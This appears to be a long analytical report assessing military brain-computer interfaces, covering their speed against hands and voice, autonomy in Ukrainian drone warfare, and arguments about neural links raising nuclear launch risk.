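Lance and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory stated the main objection in 2012. Healthy people using a mouse or speaking aloud far outperformed the BCIs of the time. They argued that this was partly because the brain already has a highly evolved and efficient way of turning intentions into action, through the muscles. A BCI that uses higher brain activity for moment-to-moment control bypasses this system. That makes sense for a paralysed person, but many BCIs for healthy people were still just extensions of devices designed for patients.

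Lance and colleagues expected the limited flow of information between people and computers to become a growing constraint, which is close to what supporters of neural command believe. But they had more hope for BCIs in uses that do not compete with manual control, such as detecting fatigue or combining a person's ability to recognise objects with a computer's processing power.

Implants have since weakened the objection. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) reports that an implant user reacted faster than able-bodied people, although they were more accurate in the simpler of two tests. But few healthy soldiers would accept brain surgery to react faster, and the caps and headbands they might accept perform much worse.

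The best reply to the objection is that hands are sometimes busy. Tech.eu's *Cerebionics wants to turn human intent into commands for machines* (2026) describes a company building a portable BCI for people whose hands, eyes or voice are already occupied. The device would be an extra way to give commands, so it would not need to outperform a free hand. It would still compete with other controls, such as the voice control for drones that one company is trying to develop (Army Times, 2025) and the eye and muscle controls that Barnea's own division is working on.

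Infantry sometimes have to stay silent, keep both hands on a weapon and watch for threats at the same time, whereas officers in a command post usually have their hands free and can speak.

### Autonomy as the alternative

As robots become more autonomous, they also need fewer instructions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the human role then moves from control to command. The paper draws on "mission command", a military practice in which a leader states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to work out the method. It argues that machines can follow some of mission command's principles only in certain contexts.

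This shift would leave less for a BCI to do. Autonomous systems would take over many of the small corrections involved in control, which suit a simple BCI. Commanders would still need to give a few detailed instructions, but they can speak or type a paragraph about purpose and limits far more easily than convey it through a headband that recognises four signals.

The war in Ukraine suggests that armed forces may adopt autonomous weapons without first adopting neural control. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that in 2024 his drones killed Russian soldiers without human direction. Castellanos-Jankiewicz gives the figures as ten drones and at least two deaths. In what the company called "Terminator Mode", the drones had no video feed or control link and attacked whatever they found in a chosen area. This account comes from the manufacturer, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully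 Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that the company has not repeated the trial.

Other systems keep a person for one decision and automate the rest. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, a newsletter article, describes drones that need a person to choose the target but can then navigate, continue despite jamming and complete the strike alone. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that will need people only at the last step. Russia is moving in the same direction. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that it struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can also find, select and attack targets without an operator, though the drones that struck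 Kyiv may not have done so.

Jamming is a strong reason for this trend, and a BCI does nothing to overcome it. A headband might shorten the path from the operator's brain to the transmitter, but the command must still travel to the drone by radio, which an enemy could block. The analysts playing the adversary in RAND's game thought an enemy might also jam the headset, because brain signals are so faint. A shielded helmet could protect the wearer, but it would add weight and might restrict vision.

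The deaths at the petrol station show that armies can adopt autonomy without making it safe. But armies have options besides the two Tayeb contrasts, neural control and full autonomy. A person can select a specific target with ordinary controls while the link to the drone works, and the drone can finish the attack if the link fails. A person then still chooses the target without a BCI, although nobody can call off the strike once contact is lost.

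### Calibration and trust

Nexithon Technologies argues that calibration and trust are the main bottlenecks. Someone whose prosthetic hand misreads a signal can try again, but someone controlling a weapon may not get a second chance. Being able to predict when the system will misread a command therefore matters more to an operator than how fast the command arrives. Prediction may be hardest late in a shift, because visual fatigue weakens the signal over a long session. Headbands with dry electrodes also pick up more interference from movement than caps that use gel.

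Some service members may also refuse BCIs because they do not want to give the government, or its machines, access to their minds. Binnendijk and colleagues found that new technology had driven most research on BCIs for combat, with little demand from the forces that would use them. They recommend introducing BCIs first among people who already rely heavily on machines, starting with devices that need no surgery and testing them for failure outside combat. They also warn that troops could come to depend on a BCI and be unable to operate without it.

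The historian Lawrence Freedman makes a more general case for reliability in the second foreword to the volume edited by Wright and colleagues. He compares armed forces to consumers who want longer battery life and get clever new features instead. He writes that trusted systems can be worth more than ones that do amazing things only for an expert user. Freedman accepts that some tasks are too fast for people, such as missile defence, where only a machine can calculate an incoming missile's path and match it to an interceptor in time. But many other military problems involve setting priorities with unreliable information, and he thinks people and machines need to work together on those.

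### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is about whether many military tasks are too fast for a person's hand but slow enough for a person's mind. Let *d* be the time someone needs to understand a situation and decide, *h* the time needed to enter the command by hand, *b* the time a BCI needs to detect and decode it, and *T* the time available. The hand is fast enough if *d* + *h* ≤ *T*, and the BCI is fast enough if *d* + *b* ≤ *T*. The BCI turns a late command into a timely one only when

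*d* + *b* ≤ *T* < *d* + *h*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deciding takes 2 seconds and entering the command takes 0.5 seconds by hand or 0.3 by BCI. The BCI makes a difference only if the deadline falls between 2.3 and 2.5 seconds, because a later deadline leaves enough time to use the hand and an earlier one is too soon for either. If the BCI is slower than the hand, there is no deadline that only the BCI can meet.

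This is a problem for the hyperwar version of the argument. As machines speed up combat, *T* shrinks and eventually falls below *d*. A faster way to send commands cannot help someone who has not yet decided. Supporters would have to shorten the decision itself, either by sending information into the brain or by having software act on early signs of an intention. The Jerusalem Post article goes further and describes "digital twins", AI models of individual commanders that would predict what they want before they can put it into words. CTech lists digital twins among the Israeli division's projects, but only to support decision-making and trust. A model that acted on its own predictions would be closer to the autonomy that supporters hope to avoid.

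Supporters and doubters also disagree about how many commands an operator will give. Supporters expect the operator to redirect a swarm again and again, so that small amounts of time saved add up, while doubters expect the operator to set a task, approve a target and leave the rest to software. A fair trial would give people the same drones and mission, then compare a BCI with voice, eye and touch controls. Comparing a BCI with a joystick on a drone that needs constant steering would favour the supporters' view, because it assumes frequent commands.

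Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides are judging technology from different periods. RAND imagined capabilities for about 2030 to 2050, while the doubters mostly judge existing devices. Both could be right, because better decoders could fix the calibration problems and errors that the doubters cite.

The argument over accountability depends on when a person has to make the decision to attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes, and rejects, a legal position that those who deploy a weapon remain responsible for what it does. If that responsibility is enough, a commander can make the important decisions before launch and doesn't need a fast link to the weapon. If a person must approve each target just before the strike, armies need a link that survives jamming, and a quicker way to send approval over it could be valuable. Armies using a neural interface for this would also have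 to show that the signal decoded from the operator's brain was a decision to attack.

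## The argument that neural links would raise nuclear risk

Supporters of neural command mostly have drones and infantry in mind. In *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* (*Arms Control Today*, 2022), Marina Favaro, who studies emerging technologies and international stability, and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, asked what the same pursuit of speed would do to nuclear decisions. Their article appears to be the fullest published version of the argument. They say the American launch process already leaves very little room for deliberation or error, and that connecting the people in it to computers through BCIs would leave even less. The devices they describe are hypothetical, and they tell readers to be sceptical of hype about human augmentation.

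### Advisers, launch crews and a warning officer

Favaro and Schwarz imagine BCIs at three points in the process. At the top, the president learns of a possible attack and sends data directly to the brains of the military advisers. The senior commander is also linked to an AI system that works through many scenarios and makes recommendations in real time.

Further down, BCIs connect the crews who launch the missiles, and the launch codes may travel over the same network.

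In the remaining scenario, which comes before any decision to launch, Favaro and Schwarz reimagine the night in September 1983 when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. They ask whether he would have questioned the warning if it had arrived directly in his brain.

The table breaks each scenario into steps. Favaro and Schwarz leave most of the assumptions unstated.

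| Scenario | Step towards worse judgement | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers | Data reach the advisers faster than in a spoken briefing | A BCI can write complex information to the brain |
| Advisers | The commander accepts the AI system's recommendation without enough checking | A BCI does not make people more critical of advice than a screen does |
| Advisers | The other advisers add little, and the president acts sooner | The president does not use the time saved for more discussion |
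| Launch crews | The crews receive, verify and carry out the order faster | The network replaces some of the manual steps |
| Launch crews | The crews miss an error | They would have caught it under the present procedure |
| Warning officer | The alert arrives directly in the officer's brain | A BCI can write complex information to the brain |
| Warning officer | The officer does not stop to question it | Nothing in the system makes the officer wait |
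| Warning officer | The officer mistakes the system's recommendation for a personal judgement | Information from the device feels like the officer's own thought |
| Warning officer | The false alarm leads to a launch | Nobody higher up rejects it |

If a BCI sped up the advisers' briefing, its effect would depend largely on how the president used the time saved. An American BCI would not change an incoming missile's flight time, so cutting a three-minute briefing to one minute would let the president order a launch two minutes sooner or spend two more minutes questioning the warning. Favaro and Schwarz think the pressure to act quickly could prevail, but they cite no evidence for this claim, which is about people and institutions rather than the device.

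The AI adviser doesn't need a BCI, because its recommendation could appear on a screen. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* predicts that AI will play a larger part in supporting nuclear decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, could therefore become a problem in nuclear command even without neural links.

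The launch-crew scenario contains a factual error. Favaro and Schwarz write that five crew members must turn their keys at the same time to launch an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) from a silo. Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button*, a US Air Force article, that the two members of a crew turn their keys together to cast one "launch vote", and that a launch requires votes from two separate crews. That makes four people, although the second vote could instead come from an airborne command post, according to the National Park Service's account of the Delta One launch centre. The number five may refer to crews, since the online magazine Inverse describes five two-person crews receiving the order and turning their keys together.

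Launch crews check that an order is authentic but not whether the attack that prompted it is real, so giving them more time would not help them catch a false warning. A single crew with doubts could not stop the launch either, because other launch centres can override its attempt to block an authorised order.

The BCI network itself may be a bigger danger than the speed it adds. At Delta One the launch switches were 12 feet apart, so nobody could turn both keys alone. Wiese also reports that the missile complex usually has no connection to outside computers. A BCI network that replaced the keys could weaken both protections, even if it saved no time.

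The warning-officer scenario depends most heavily on technology that does not exist. Jolivet explains that brain stimulation in people affects millions or even billions of cells at once. Neuroscientists do not know the code that neurons use to communicate, or whether every brain uses the same one. He considers writing information to the brain in any meaningful way "a distant prospect".

Favaro and Schwarz also get some of the history wrong. They place the Petrov incident "nearly 30 years" before their 2022 article. The gap was 38 years, although they give the correct year later. More seriously, they claim that if Petrov had reported the warning as real, the Soviet Union would have launched a nuclear strike. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, quotes Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, who disagrees. He says that alerts went up the chain of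 command automatically and that Petrov could neither approve nor stop a launch. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, and would have fired only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

A BCI might have weakened Petrov's judgement, but on Podvig's account, one misled officer could not have started a war. A similar mistake would be more dangerous in a country prepared to launch on warning, before any warheads arrive.

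### Speed, deliberation and the blurred line

Favaro and Schwarz combine three mechanisms: information travels faster, people deliberate less, and people lose track of which judgements are their own. Any of these could occur without the others.

Sending an order faster does not by itself damage anyone's judgement. Ordinary networks can carry launch codes, and a BCI that sent a simple order would only have to read from the brain. Such a BCI might not even be fast. UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026), which summarises an expert conference held by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes active BCIs as slow, noisy and inaccurate.

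People can also deliberate less even if transmission gets no faster. A commander might trust an AI recommendation on a screen, or designers might remove a step where someone has to confirm an order, and neither requires writing to the brain.

Giving people more information could even slow them down. Favaro and Schwarz list both mental overload and faster action among the dangers, but an overloaded person may freeze. Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022) warn in *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* that too much information could cause "confusion and decision paralysis". Such paralysis could be disastrous in a crisis, but it is a different danger from acting too soon.

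Favaro and Schwarz also treat "algorithmic bias" as another name for automation bias, but algorithmic bias usually means a systematic skew in a program's output. An adviser could trust an accurate program too readily, or could examine a skewed one carefully and still miss the skew. Training advisers to be more critical would help with automation bias but would not correct a skewed program.

The risk most specific to BCIs is that an officer may struggle to tell machine advice from their own judgement. In the strongest case, the officer receives a detailed recommendation and experiences it as their own conclusion. This would require a device that can write detailed information to the brain.

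Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, describes a weaker form that requires much less. A "closed-loop" device monitors the brain for states such as anxiety or mental overload, then stimulates it to change them. The wearer may not notice. Kamienski compares this to autocorrect, which sometimes changes a writer's meaning before the writer sees it. He accepts that such devices cannot implant motives or goals, but thinks they could narrow the options a person considers.

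Kamienski writes about soldiers in general. In nuclear command, a device like this might calm a warning officer who had good reason to be uneasy, but it could not confirm that an attack was real. It could calm the officer even if there were an hour to decide, so slowing the process would not remove the risk.

### Support and disagreement

In their 2025 primer, Mantellassi and Madziwa repeat the concerns about lost time and blurred judgement but apply them to AI-enabled weapons in general. They cite Favaro and Schwarz for both points and add no new evidence, so this does little to strengthen the case. They also warn of an "enhancement race", another idea from Favaro and Schwarz's article, in which states accept riskier devices for fear of falling behind.

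UNIDIR's conference summary gives arguments on both sides. BCIs might strengthen human control by helping people keep pace with machines, but only if the systems were very reliable, and their reliability is not yet well understood. The summary also warns that neurotechnology could let people operate weapons remotely with several stages of human deliberation removed.

There appears to be no published rebuttal of Favaro and Schwarz. The clearest opposing view came three years before their article, when Afina argued in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* (2019) that a BCI with a fail-safe might give people more control over urgent decisions. In Afina's example, an AI system suggests a response to an alert of incoming missiles, and the user can decide in time whether to carry it out. Afina thinks that relying on gut feeling alone is risky, and that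 more complete data could help people test it.

Petrov's experience partly supports Afina. Favaro and Schwarz say he acted on intuition, but Korducki reports that he also doubted the alarm because he had learned to expect hundreds of missiles, not a handful, and because radar had not confirmed the attack. A system that drew his attention to the missing radar confirmation might have made him more confident that the alarm was false.

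Afina's fail-safe would stop a machine from acting before a person had agreed. But it would not help someone who had mistaken the machine's suggestion for their own idea, because they would see no reason to override it.

A month before Favaro and Schwarz, Durkalec and colleagues listed the technologies most likely to affect nuclear decisions between 2025 and 2030. The list included AI, AI-enabled cyber operations, space systems, autonomous systems, hypersonic weapons and quantum technology, but not BCIs. They argued that such technologies could help or hinder deliberation, and that national leaders rarely decide on technological grounds alone. The omission of BCIs is only a weak objection to Favaro and Schwarz, who were exploring a more distant possibility, but nothing made public by the end of 2026 suggests that BCIs belonged on the list.

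### BCIs as a target

Favaro and Schwarz mention hacking only briefly. John Patrissi, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, made it his main concern in a 2026 HSToday article, *Neurowarfare’s Threat to Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He argues that the American system relies on human operators as a safeguard, which gives adversaries a reason to confuse or incapacitate those operators. US Strategic Command already plans to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Patrissi expects military leaders to consider BCIs as well, and thinks each new link would give adversaries another target.

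Patrissi describes three kinds of attack on a BCI. An adversary might intercept the data passing between the device and a computer, inject false signals so that the device gives the wrong output, or jam the device. A false signal might help to trigger an unwarranted launch, whereas jamming might delay a genuine order. Unlike Patrissi, Favaro and Schwarz worry mainly about devices that work as designed.

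Some of the threats he lists have little to do with BCIs. He refers to reports that adversaries are experimenting with ultrasound and microwaves to disrupt the brain from a distance. If such weapons worked, they would also threaten an officer who had never worn a BCI.

Patrissi calls the vulnerabilities that BCIs would create "still notional", but in his conclusion he writes as if BCI integration had already made the nuclear system more vulnerable. The first description fits the public record better. He recommends encryption and strict security standards before any BCI enters the system, international rules against tampering with neural signals, and training to help operators recognise manipulation. Encryption would protect data in transit, but it could not repair a signal that an attacker corrupted before encryption. He does not consider keeping BCIs out of nuclear command, which would avoid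 the new vulnerabilities.

### The case for monitoring crews

Favaro and Schwarz also think some forms of augmentation could make nuclear accidents less likely. Sensors might show when isolation, monotony or lack of sleep had impaired a missile crew, so commanders could give the crew a break. Favaro and Schwarz say crews on long alerts have reported hallucinations, slowed movements and poor vigilance. The only source they cite in this passage is a 1983 paper on psychiatric illness in military aircrew, but there is more direct evidence that missile crews are tired.

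According to *Silver Lining Study* (2024), American missile officers have traditionally worked a three-day cycle: an alert shift of at least 24 hours, 24 hours for travel and administration, and 24 hours off. In a 2020 health assessment, 76 per cent of respondents said they struggled to be rested for duty, and 29 per cent said they never felt adequately rested. RAND had earlier interviewed about 100 launch officers, guards, maintenance workers and others in the missile force and found that they often felt burnt out, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missileer Burnout?* (2013).

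Monitoring a crew would require only a passive BCI, which does not have to be fast. Mantellassi and Madziwa caution that the brain-imaging methods for detecting mental strain are still expensive and hard to carry. Portability would matter less in a launch centre, where officers work at fixed consoles. These officers would also move less than soldiers in the field, which would make their EEG easier to read.

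However, the 2020 assessment suggests that many officers already know they are tired. Shorter shifts would address fatigue more directly than a monitoring headband, which would be more useful for catching lapses that people do not notice in themselves. Favaro and Schwarz suggest studying past nuclear near misses to see whether augmentation could have made them less likely.

The Air Force's Personnel Reliability Program already checks that people with access to nuclear weapons are mentally and physically fit for the job. Wiese explains that it is meant to exclude both people who might launch without an order and people who might refuse to launch when ordered. A brain monitor might detect the same signs of stress in an officer with good reason to doubt an order as in one who was unfit for duty. If commanders automatically replaced anyone who seemed under strain, they could remove the person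 most likely to question a mistake.

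## How much time a neural interface saves

Healthy people usually give ordinary commands faster by hand or voice than through a BCI, although supporters and critics of neural command both expect a BCI to make people faster. In the best-documented test of a quick reaction, sensors on the head and leg detected a driver's emergency stop about 130 milliseconds early, a fifth of the time drivers took to react. A BCI may save more time when someone sorts thousands of images, because a small gain on each one adds up.

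### The parts of a reaction

When the car ahead brakes, drivers have to see the brake light, recognise the danger, choose to brake and move a foot before their own car begins to slow. Scientific American's *Fast Brake* gives an average reaction time of 660 milliseconds for a simulator study in Berlin, and the car then takes additional time to respond. Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016) write in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* that a full second can easily pass before the vehicle slows effectively, even if the driver decided to brake several hundred milliseconds earlier.

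The table divides that second into stages. The two totals come from the Berlin work, but the stage times are assumptions, and in a real brain the stages overlap.

| Stage | Assumed time | What a BCI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the light | 100 ms | Nothing |
| Recognising the danger | 200 ms | Nothing, though it can detect the brain's response |
| Choosing to brake | 100 ms | Nothing, unless it acts before the choice is complete |
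| Moving the foot | 260 ms | It can replace the movement, but decoding takes time |
| Response of the car | 340 ms | Nothing |

On these numbers, an instant decoder would save 260 milliseconds, about a quarter of the total, and one that needed 130 milliseconds to reach a reliable answer would save 130.

Designers can often save more time by simplifying the choice, which requires no headset. Reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of options. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* traces this result, called Hick's law, to a 1952 experiment. Researchers measure such choices in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that people manage about 5 bits per second in these tests. At that rate, each doubling of the number of options adds about 0.2 seconds, so cutting a menu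 from eight commands to two would save about 0.4 seconds, three times as much as the braking system.

The braking system was quick because it used the brain's natural response to an emergency. Active BCIs that rely on imagined movement are much slower. Saha, Mamun and colleagues (2019), in *Progress in Brain Computer Interfaces*, write that this kind of control "seems too slow for action control" in virtual reality and video games. They also report that 15 to 30 per cent of people do not produce signals strong enough to operate a BCI.

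### Braking before the foot moves

Stefan Haufe and colleagues published the simulator study as *EEG potentials predict upcoming emergency brakings during simulated driving* (2011). Eighteen people drove at 100 km/h, 20 metres behind a computer-controlled car that braked sharply every 20 to 40 seconds, and they had to brake at once to avoid a crash. Each drove for three 45-minute blocks while wearing two muscle sensors on the right leg and 64 EEG electrodes.

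Blankertz and Haufe worked on both the study and the later review. The review describes three overlapping signals in the EEG. The first was the brain's visual response to the flashing brake light. The second was the P300, a wave that typically appears about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something important or unexpected. The third was the readiness potential, which builds up as the brain prepares a movement, here pressing the pedal.

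The researchers trained software to tell emergencies from normal driving, then compared a version that used every sensor with versions that lacked the EEG, the muscle sensors or both. The brain and muscle signals improved detection between about 200 and 1,000 milliseconds after the brake light came on. The team estimated from a simple real-time version that the system would save 130 milliseconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about 3.6 metres in that time.

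Haufe said in The Engineer's *Drivers’ brain signals could help reduce braking distances* that the figure was an average over all possible detection thresholds. It is hard to apply to a real car because some of those thresholds are too sensitive for anyone to drive with. The saving at an acceptable rate of false activations could be quite different. A headset without the leg sensors might also do worse than the full system.

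The team repeated the experiment with 20 people in a real car on a closed test track and found the same pattern of brain signals, which is good evidence that the effect is not specific to the simulator. But drivers on a test track expect to brake. *EEG-Based Detection of Braking Intention Under Different Car Driving Conditions* notes that the earlier braking studies left out stress, workload and fatigue, all of which a soldier would experience.

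*Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving* (Nguyen and Chung, 2019) reports a far larger saving. In a test with ten people, a system using eight EEG channels and a motion sensor detected the intention to brake about 600 milliseconds before the driver braked, with 91 per cent accuracy. If these drivers had reacted as quickly as the ones in Berlin, the software would have detected the intention 60 milliseconds after the emergency began, before anyone could have recognised it. These drivers may have been slower, which would have left more time to save.

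The interface saves part of the 130 milliseconds by acting before the driver can change their mind. A driver might prepare to brake and then see that swerving would be safer. Blankertz told Scientific American that the researchers could not tell from the brain signal "where is the point of no return". Waiting for a clearer sign of commitment would reduce the time saved.

Cars can also react without the driver. When Haufe's team published, the most advanced braking assistants used external sensors to detect a likely crash and took basic precautions, then braked fully once the driver touched the pedal. A BCI would supply the driver's confirmation a little sooner. A car that braked fully using its sensors alone would save the whole 660 milliseconds.

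### Searching images ten at a time

Military analysts have more images than they can examine, and a BCI could help them make a quick first pass. A screen shows up to ten images a second in the same spot, too fast for the viewer to press a button after each one. An EEG cap records the P300, a brain response that tends to follow a target, and software flags the image that caused it. The viewer then examines the flagged images closely.

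*In a Blink of an Eye and a Switch of a Transistor* (Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues, 2010) describes one such system. DARPA paid for an earlier prototype that showed the viewer video at ten times normal speed. Sajda told MIT Technology Review that the aim was to speed up visual search by 300 per cent.

DARPA's Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, launched in 2008, applied the idea in the field. It had a 120-megapixel camera on a tripod, software that picked out possible targets, and an EEG cap for the operator, who saw about ten images a second. DARPA's own account, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), reports that the camera and software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour, which fell to five an hour when an operator wore the cap. The system recognised 91 per cent of targets, and adding a commercial radar raised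 this to 100 per cent. DARPA says soldiers using existing equipment missed at least 47 per cent.

MIT Technology Review gives the false-alarm rates as 35 per cent without a person and 0.2 per cent with one. DARPA's two counts give the same rates when divided by the 2,304 "target events" an hour that it mentions. The participants reviewed footage recorded at military sites in the desert and rainforest, according to the magazine. DARPA also lists field tests in Arizona, Hawaii and California, but the published percentages are little evidence of how the cap would perform on a moving soldier under fire.

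DARPA also compared software alone with software plus a person wearing an EEG cap, so the drop in false alarms from 810 to five does not show how much the EEG contributed. A person who looked at the same images and pressed a button might have rejected most of the false alarms too. The project's data could help to show whether the EEG made a difference. *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* reports that participants in one of the project's experiments watched two short clips a second, one in ten of which showed a person or vehicle, and also pressed a button for each target. The software in the comparison is more than a decade old, and better software would leave fewer false alarms for a person to remove.

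Fast presentation can help people search images even without a BCI. Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, gave people the same total time to search either a whole image or a quick series of its parts. The series could make them more accurate. Some of the benefit credited to the BCI may therefore come from how the images are shown.

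Research on the EEG version continues. In *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI* (2025), people viewed ten images a second, looking for planes in satellite images, cars in drone images and people in street scenes. About 4 per cent of the images contained a target. The method needs targets to be rare, because the P300 is a brain response to something that stands out. It would suit searching for one launcher in a thousand pictures of empty desert better than counting vehicles in a crowded depot.

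The time saved can be large. Suppose an analyst normally spends one second on each of 10,000 images, so the first pass takes 2 hours and 47 minutes. At ten images a second, it takes 17 minutes, plus breaks. These timings are invented, and the analyst still has to examine the flagged images in either case. The saving comes from not stopping after each image. The analyst doesn't recognise any single image sooner, because the P300 still takes about 300 milliseconds to appear.

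### Pooling several people's brain signals

One person's P300 is hard to pick out of a single EEG recording. Researchers at the University of Essex have tried combining recordings from several people watching the same images. *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting*, part of this work, calls such a system a collaborative BCI. If the noise in each person's recording were independent, averaging four people's recordings would halve it, because noise falls with the square root of the number of recordings. The choice of people also matters, and *Group-member selection for RSVP-based collaborative brain-computer interfaces* examines whom to include.

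The Essex researchers have applied a similar idea to group decisions. In *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making* (2014), Poli, Valeriani and Cinel showed people two visual patterns in quick succession and asked whether they were the same. Each participant answered by hand, without talking to the others, and software used the EEG and response time to estimate how likely the answer was to be wrong. Weighting the answers by these estimates produced better group decisions than a simple majority vote.

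An invented example shows why this can work. Three analysts vote on whether a blurred image shows a missile launcher. Two of them each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and the third, who had a better look, has a 90 per cent chance. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 79 per cent of the time. The best rule gives each vote a weight of log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the chance that the vote is right. The third analyst's vote then outweighs the other two combined, so the group follows that analyst and is right 90 per cent of the time.

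The gain depends on a good estimate of *p*. The analysts could also simply say how sure they were, and this would be the obvious alternative to test against the EEG. The method mainly improves accuracy. It saves time only if it replaces a discussion or a second look, and the group still has to wait for its slowest member.

### Bits per second

Researchers compare BCIs by their information transfer rate, the amount of choice a user can convey per second after allowing for errors. The usual measure, known as the Wolpaw formula, gives the bits in one selection:

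*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)]

*N* is the number of options and *P* is the chance that the system picks the one the user meant. The first term is the information in a perfect selection. The other two terms are zero or negative and subtract the information lost to errors. Dividing *B* by the seconds each selection takes gives the rate.

A hypothetical headband offers four drone commands with 90 per cent accuracy. A perfect choice among four carries 2 bits, but errors remove 0.63, leaving 1.37. If each selection takes two seconds, the rate is 0.69 bits per second. With the same four commands on buttons, 99 per cent accuracy and half a second per press, each press carries 1.90 bits and the rate is 3.8 bits per second, more than five times as high. These accuracies and timings are assumptions, but many caps take longer than two seconds. In Canal and colleagues'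 swarm experiment, where 21.8 per cent of two-way choices were wrong and each took five seconds, the rate was about 0.05 bits per second.

The formula is a poor guide to safety. If the headband's designers lowered its accuracy to 70 per cent so that it could respond in 0.8 seconds, its rate would rise from 0.69 to 0.80 bits per second, even though it would get three commands in ten wrong. The formula also leaves out false activations that occur while the operator is only watching.

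### Caps and implants against hands and voices

*Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 people without disabilities moved a pointer to targets on a screen, using a mouse and a commercial headband. The mouse conveyed 5 to 6 bits per second and the headband about 0.4.

The test was somewhat unfair to the headband because everyone used the mouse first and had years of practice with it, compared with a little over an hour of training on the headband. But the headband relied mostly on signals from muscles and eye movements, and users clenched their jaws to click. Devices that use EEG alone can be even slower. Pino and colleagues cite pointing rates of 0.12 and 0.18 bits per second for two of them, and 0.82 for a headset that reads the brain's visual response to the targets.

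Scalp systems do better when the user picks from a screen of flickering symbols. *Symbiotic Brain-Machine Drawing via Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) used ten targets and four seconds per selection, for a theoretical maximum of 0.83 bits per second. Laboratory spelling systems have been much faster. *Enhancing Detection of SSVEPs for a High-Speed Brain Speller* (Nakanishi et al., 2018) reported 325 bits per minute, or 5.4 per second, about as fast as a mouse. But the user has to stare at the right symbol, and an eye-tracking camera could often identify it too.

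Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decoded imagined handwriting in 2021 at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decoded attempted speech in 2023 at 62 words a minute. Neuralink reported in its *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) that its first user had moved a cursor at 8 bits per second.

| Method | Bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 13 to 39 | Words only, or every sound |
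| Expert typing | 10 | 120 words a minute |
| Implant, cursor | 8 | One user, reported by the company |
| Mouse | 5 to 6 | 48 people |
| Scalp EEG, flickering symbols | 5.4 | Laboratory speller |
| Implant, speech | about 5 | 62 words a minute, before allowing for errors |
| Implant, handwriting | 1.5 | 90 characters a minute |
| Scalp EEG, pointing | 0.1 to 0.8 | Three small studies |
| Headband using muscle, eye and brain signals | 0.4 | 48 people |

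The rows use different tasks and methods, so small differences between them mean little. The best implants have come close to ordinary hand control. That is a remarkable result for someone who cannot move, but a healthy drone operator would need surgery and would still work at roughly the speed of a mouse.

### The ten-bits-per-second argument

Better electrodes might raise these rates further. However, Zheng and Meister argue that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second however people express themselves, because thinking is slow. They disagree with Elon Musk, who has said that Neuralink's purpose is to solve a "bandwidth problem" caused by fingers being too slow to communicate with a computer.

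Their measure counts only differences that change the result of a task. How hard a typist hits each key, for example, does not count because it does not change the text. An expert typist produces two words a second, with about five letters each. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces 10 bits per second. Meister said in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that 10 bits per second amounts to about 1,000 possible outputs in the next second.

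To check whether finger speed was the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the solver inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits during the inspection, or 11.8 bits per second. The solving took about 7.3 seconds, but it should have taken far longer than the inspection if slow hands had been holding him back.

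Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through a neural interface at about 10 bits per second, and say he could use a telephone instead. The senses gather about a billion bits per second, but people can follow only one train of thought at a time. This limit matters for the hope that a BCI would let one person direct a large drone swarm, because a faster link would not let an operator think about two drones at once.

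Their own table includes higher figures, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech. Part of the gap comes from what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) gives 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech but about 13 for the words. The lower figure is more relevant to military commands, because an officer's pronunciation doesn't change the order. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives an even lower figure, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the mental control that selects and prioritises information.

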